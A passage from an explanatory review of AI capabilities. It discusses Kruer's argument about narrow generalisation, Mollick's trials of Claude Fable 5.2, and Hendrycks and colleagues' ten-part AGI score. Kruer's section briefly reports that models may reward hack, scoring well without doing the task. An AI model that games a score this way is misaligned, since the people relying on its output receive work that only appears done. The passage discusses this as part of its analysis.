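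Kruer is more pessimistic in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. The title refers to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI's agents solved in September 2026. Kruer calls this the best case for AI, because the theorem already states precisely what counts as success. On other kinds of problem, Kruer argues, models generalise only to tasks close to their training tasks, and small changes make them fail or reward hack, meaning they find a way to score well without doing the job. The remedy is for experts to specify tasks rigorously, which can cost more than doing the work. Kruer estimates that a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for each design engineer.

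If Kruer is right, progress on both long tasks and defences may depend on how precisely people specify the agent's goal and what it must never do. OpenAI's experiments on longer reasoning support the point about defences, since extra reasoning helped least when the rules were ambiguous. But recent models handle unfamiliar work well, which is hard to reconcile with Kruer's claim about narrow generalisation.

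In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console. It worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games at the first attempt. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, defined as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

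The remaining weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgement. Fable's first version of a literature course was accurate but joyless. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not find any of them on its own. Mollick also stopped the business experiment before the model had to run the company, so the example is better evidence of its ability to make a plan than of its ability to keep to one for a year. These were a few projects by one experienced user, and Mollick did not describe anyone planting hostile instructions in the agendas.

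### Scoring general intelligence by its parts

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided it into ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

The 30-point gain over those two years was very uneven. Reasoning on new problems rose from 0 to 7 and mathematics from 4 to 10, while long-term memory storage stayed at 0, retrieval from memory at 4 and speed at 3. Hendrycks and colleagues still consider the abilities deeply interdependent, and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would be severely impaired. Developers can hide such a gap for a while by giving a model a very long text to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to fail on tasks that require weeks of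 accumulated context.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires high scores on all its abilities together, but it doesn't cover everything an agent needs. It includes planning only as one of five parts of reasoning, where it means devising a sequence of actions, not carrying it out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency. The items closest to resistance to attack are recognising distorted images and avoiding invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the answers. None of this involves an attacker who keeps searching for an input that makes the model fail.
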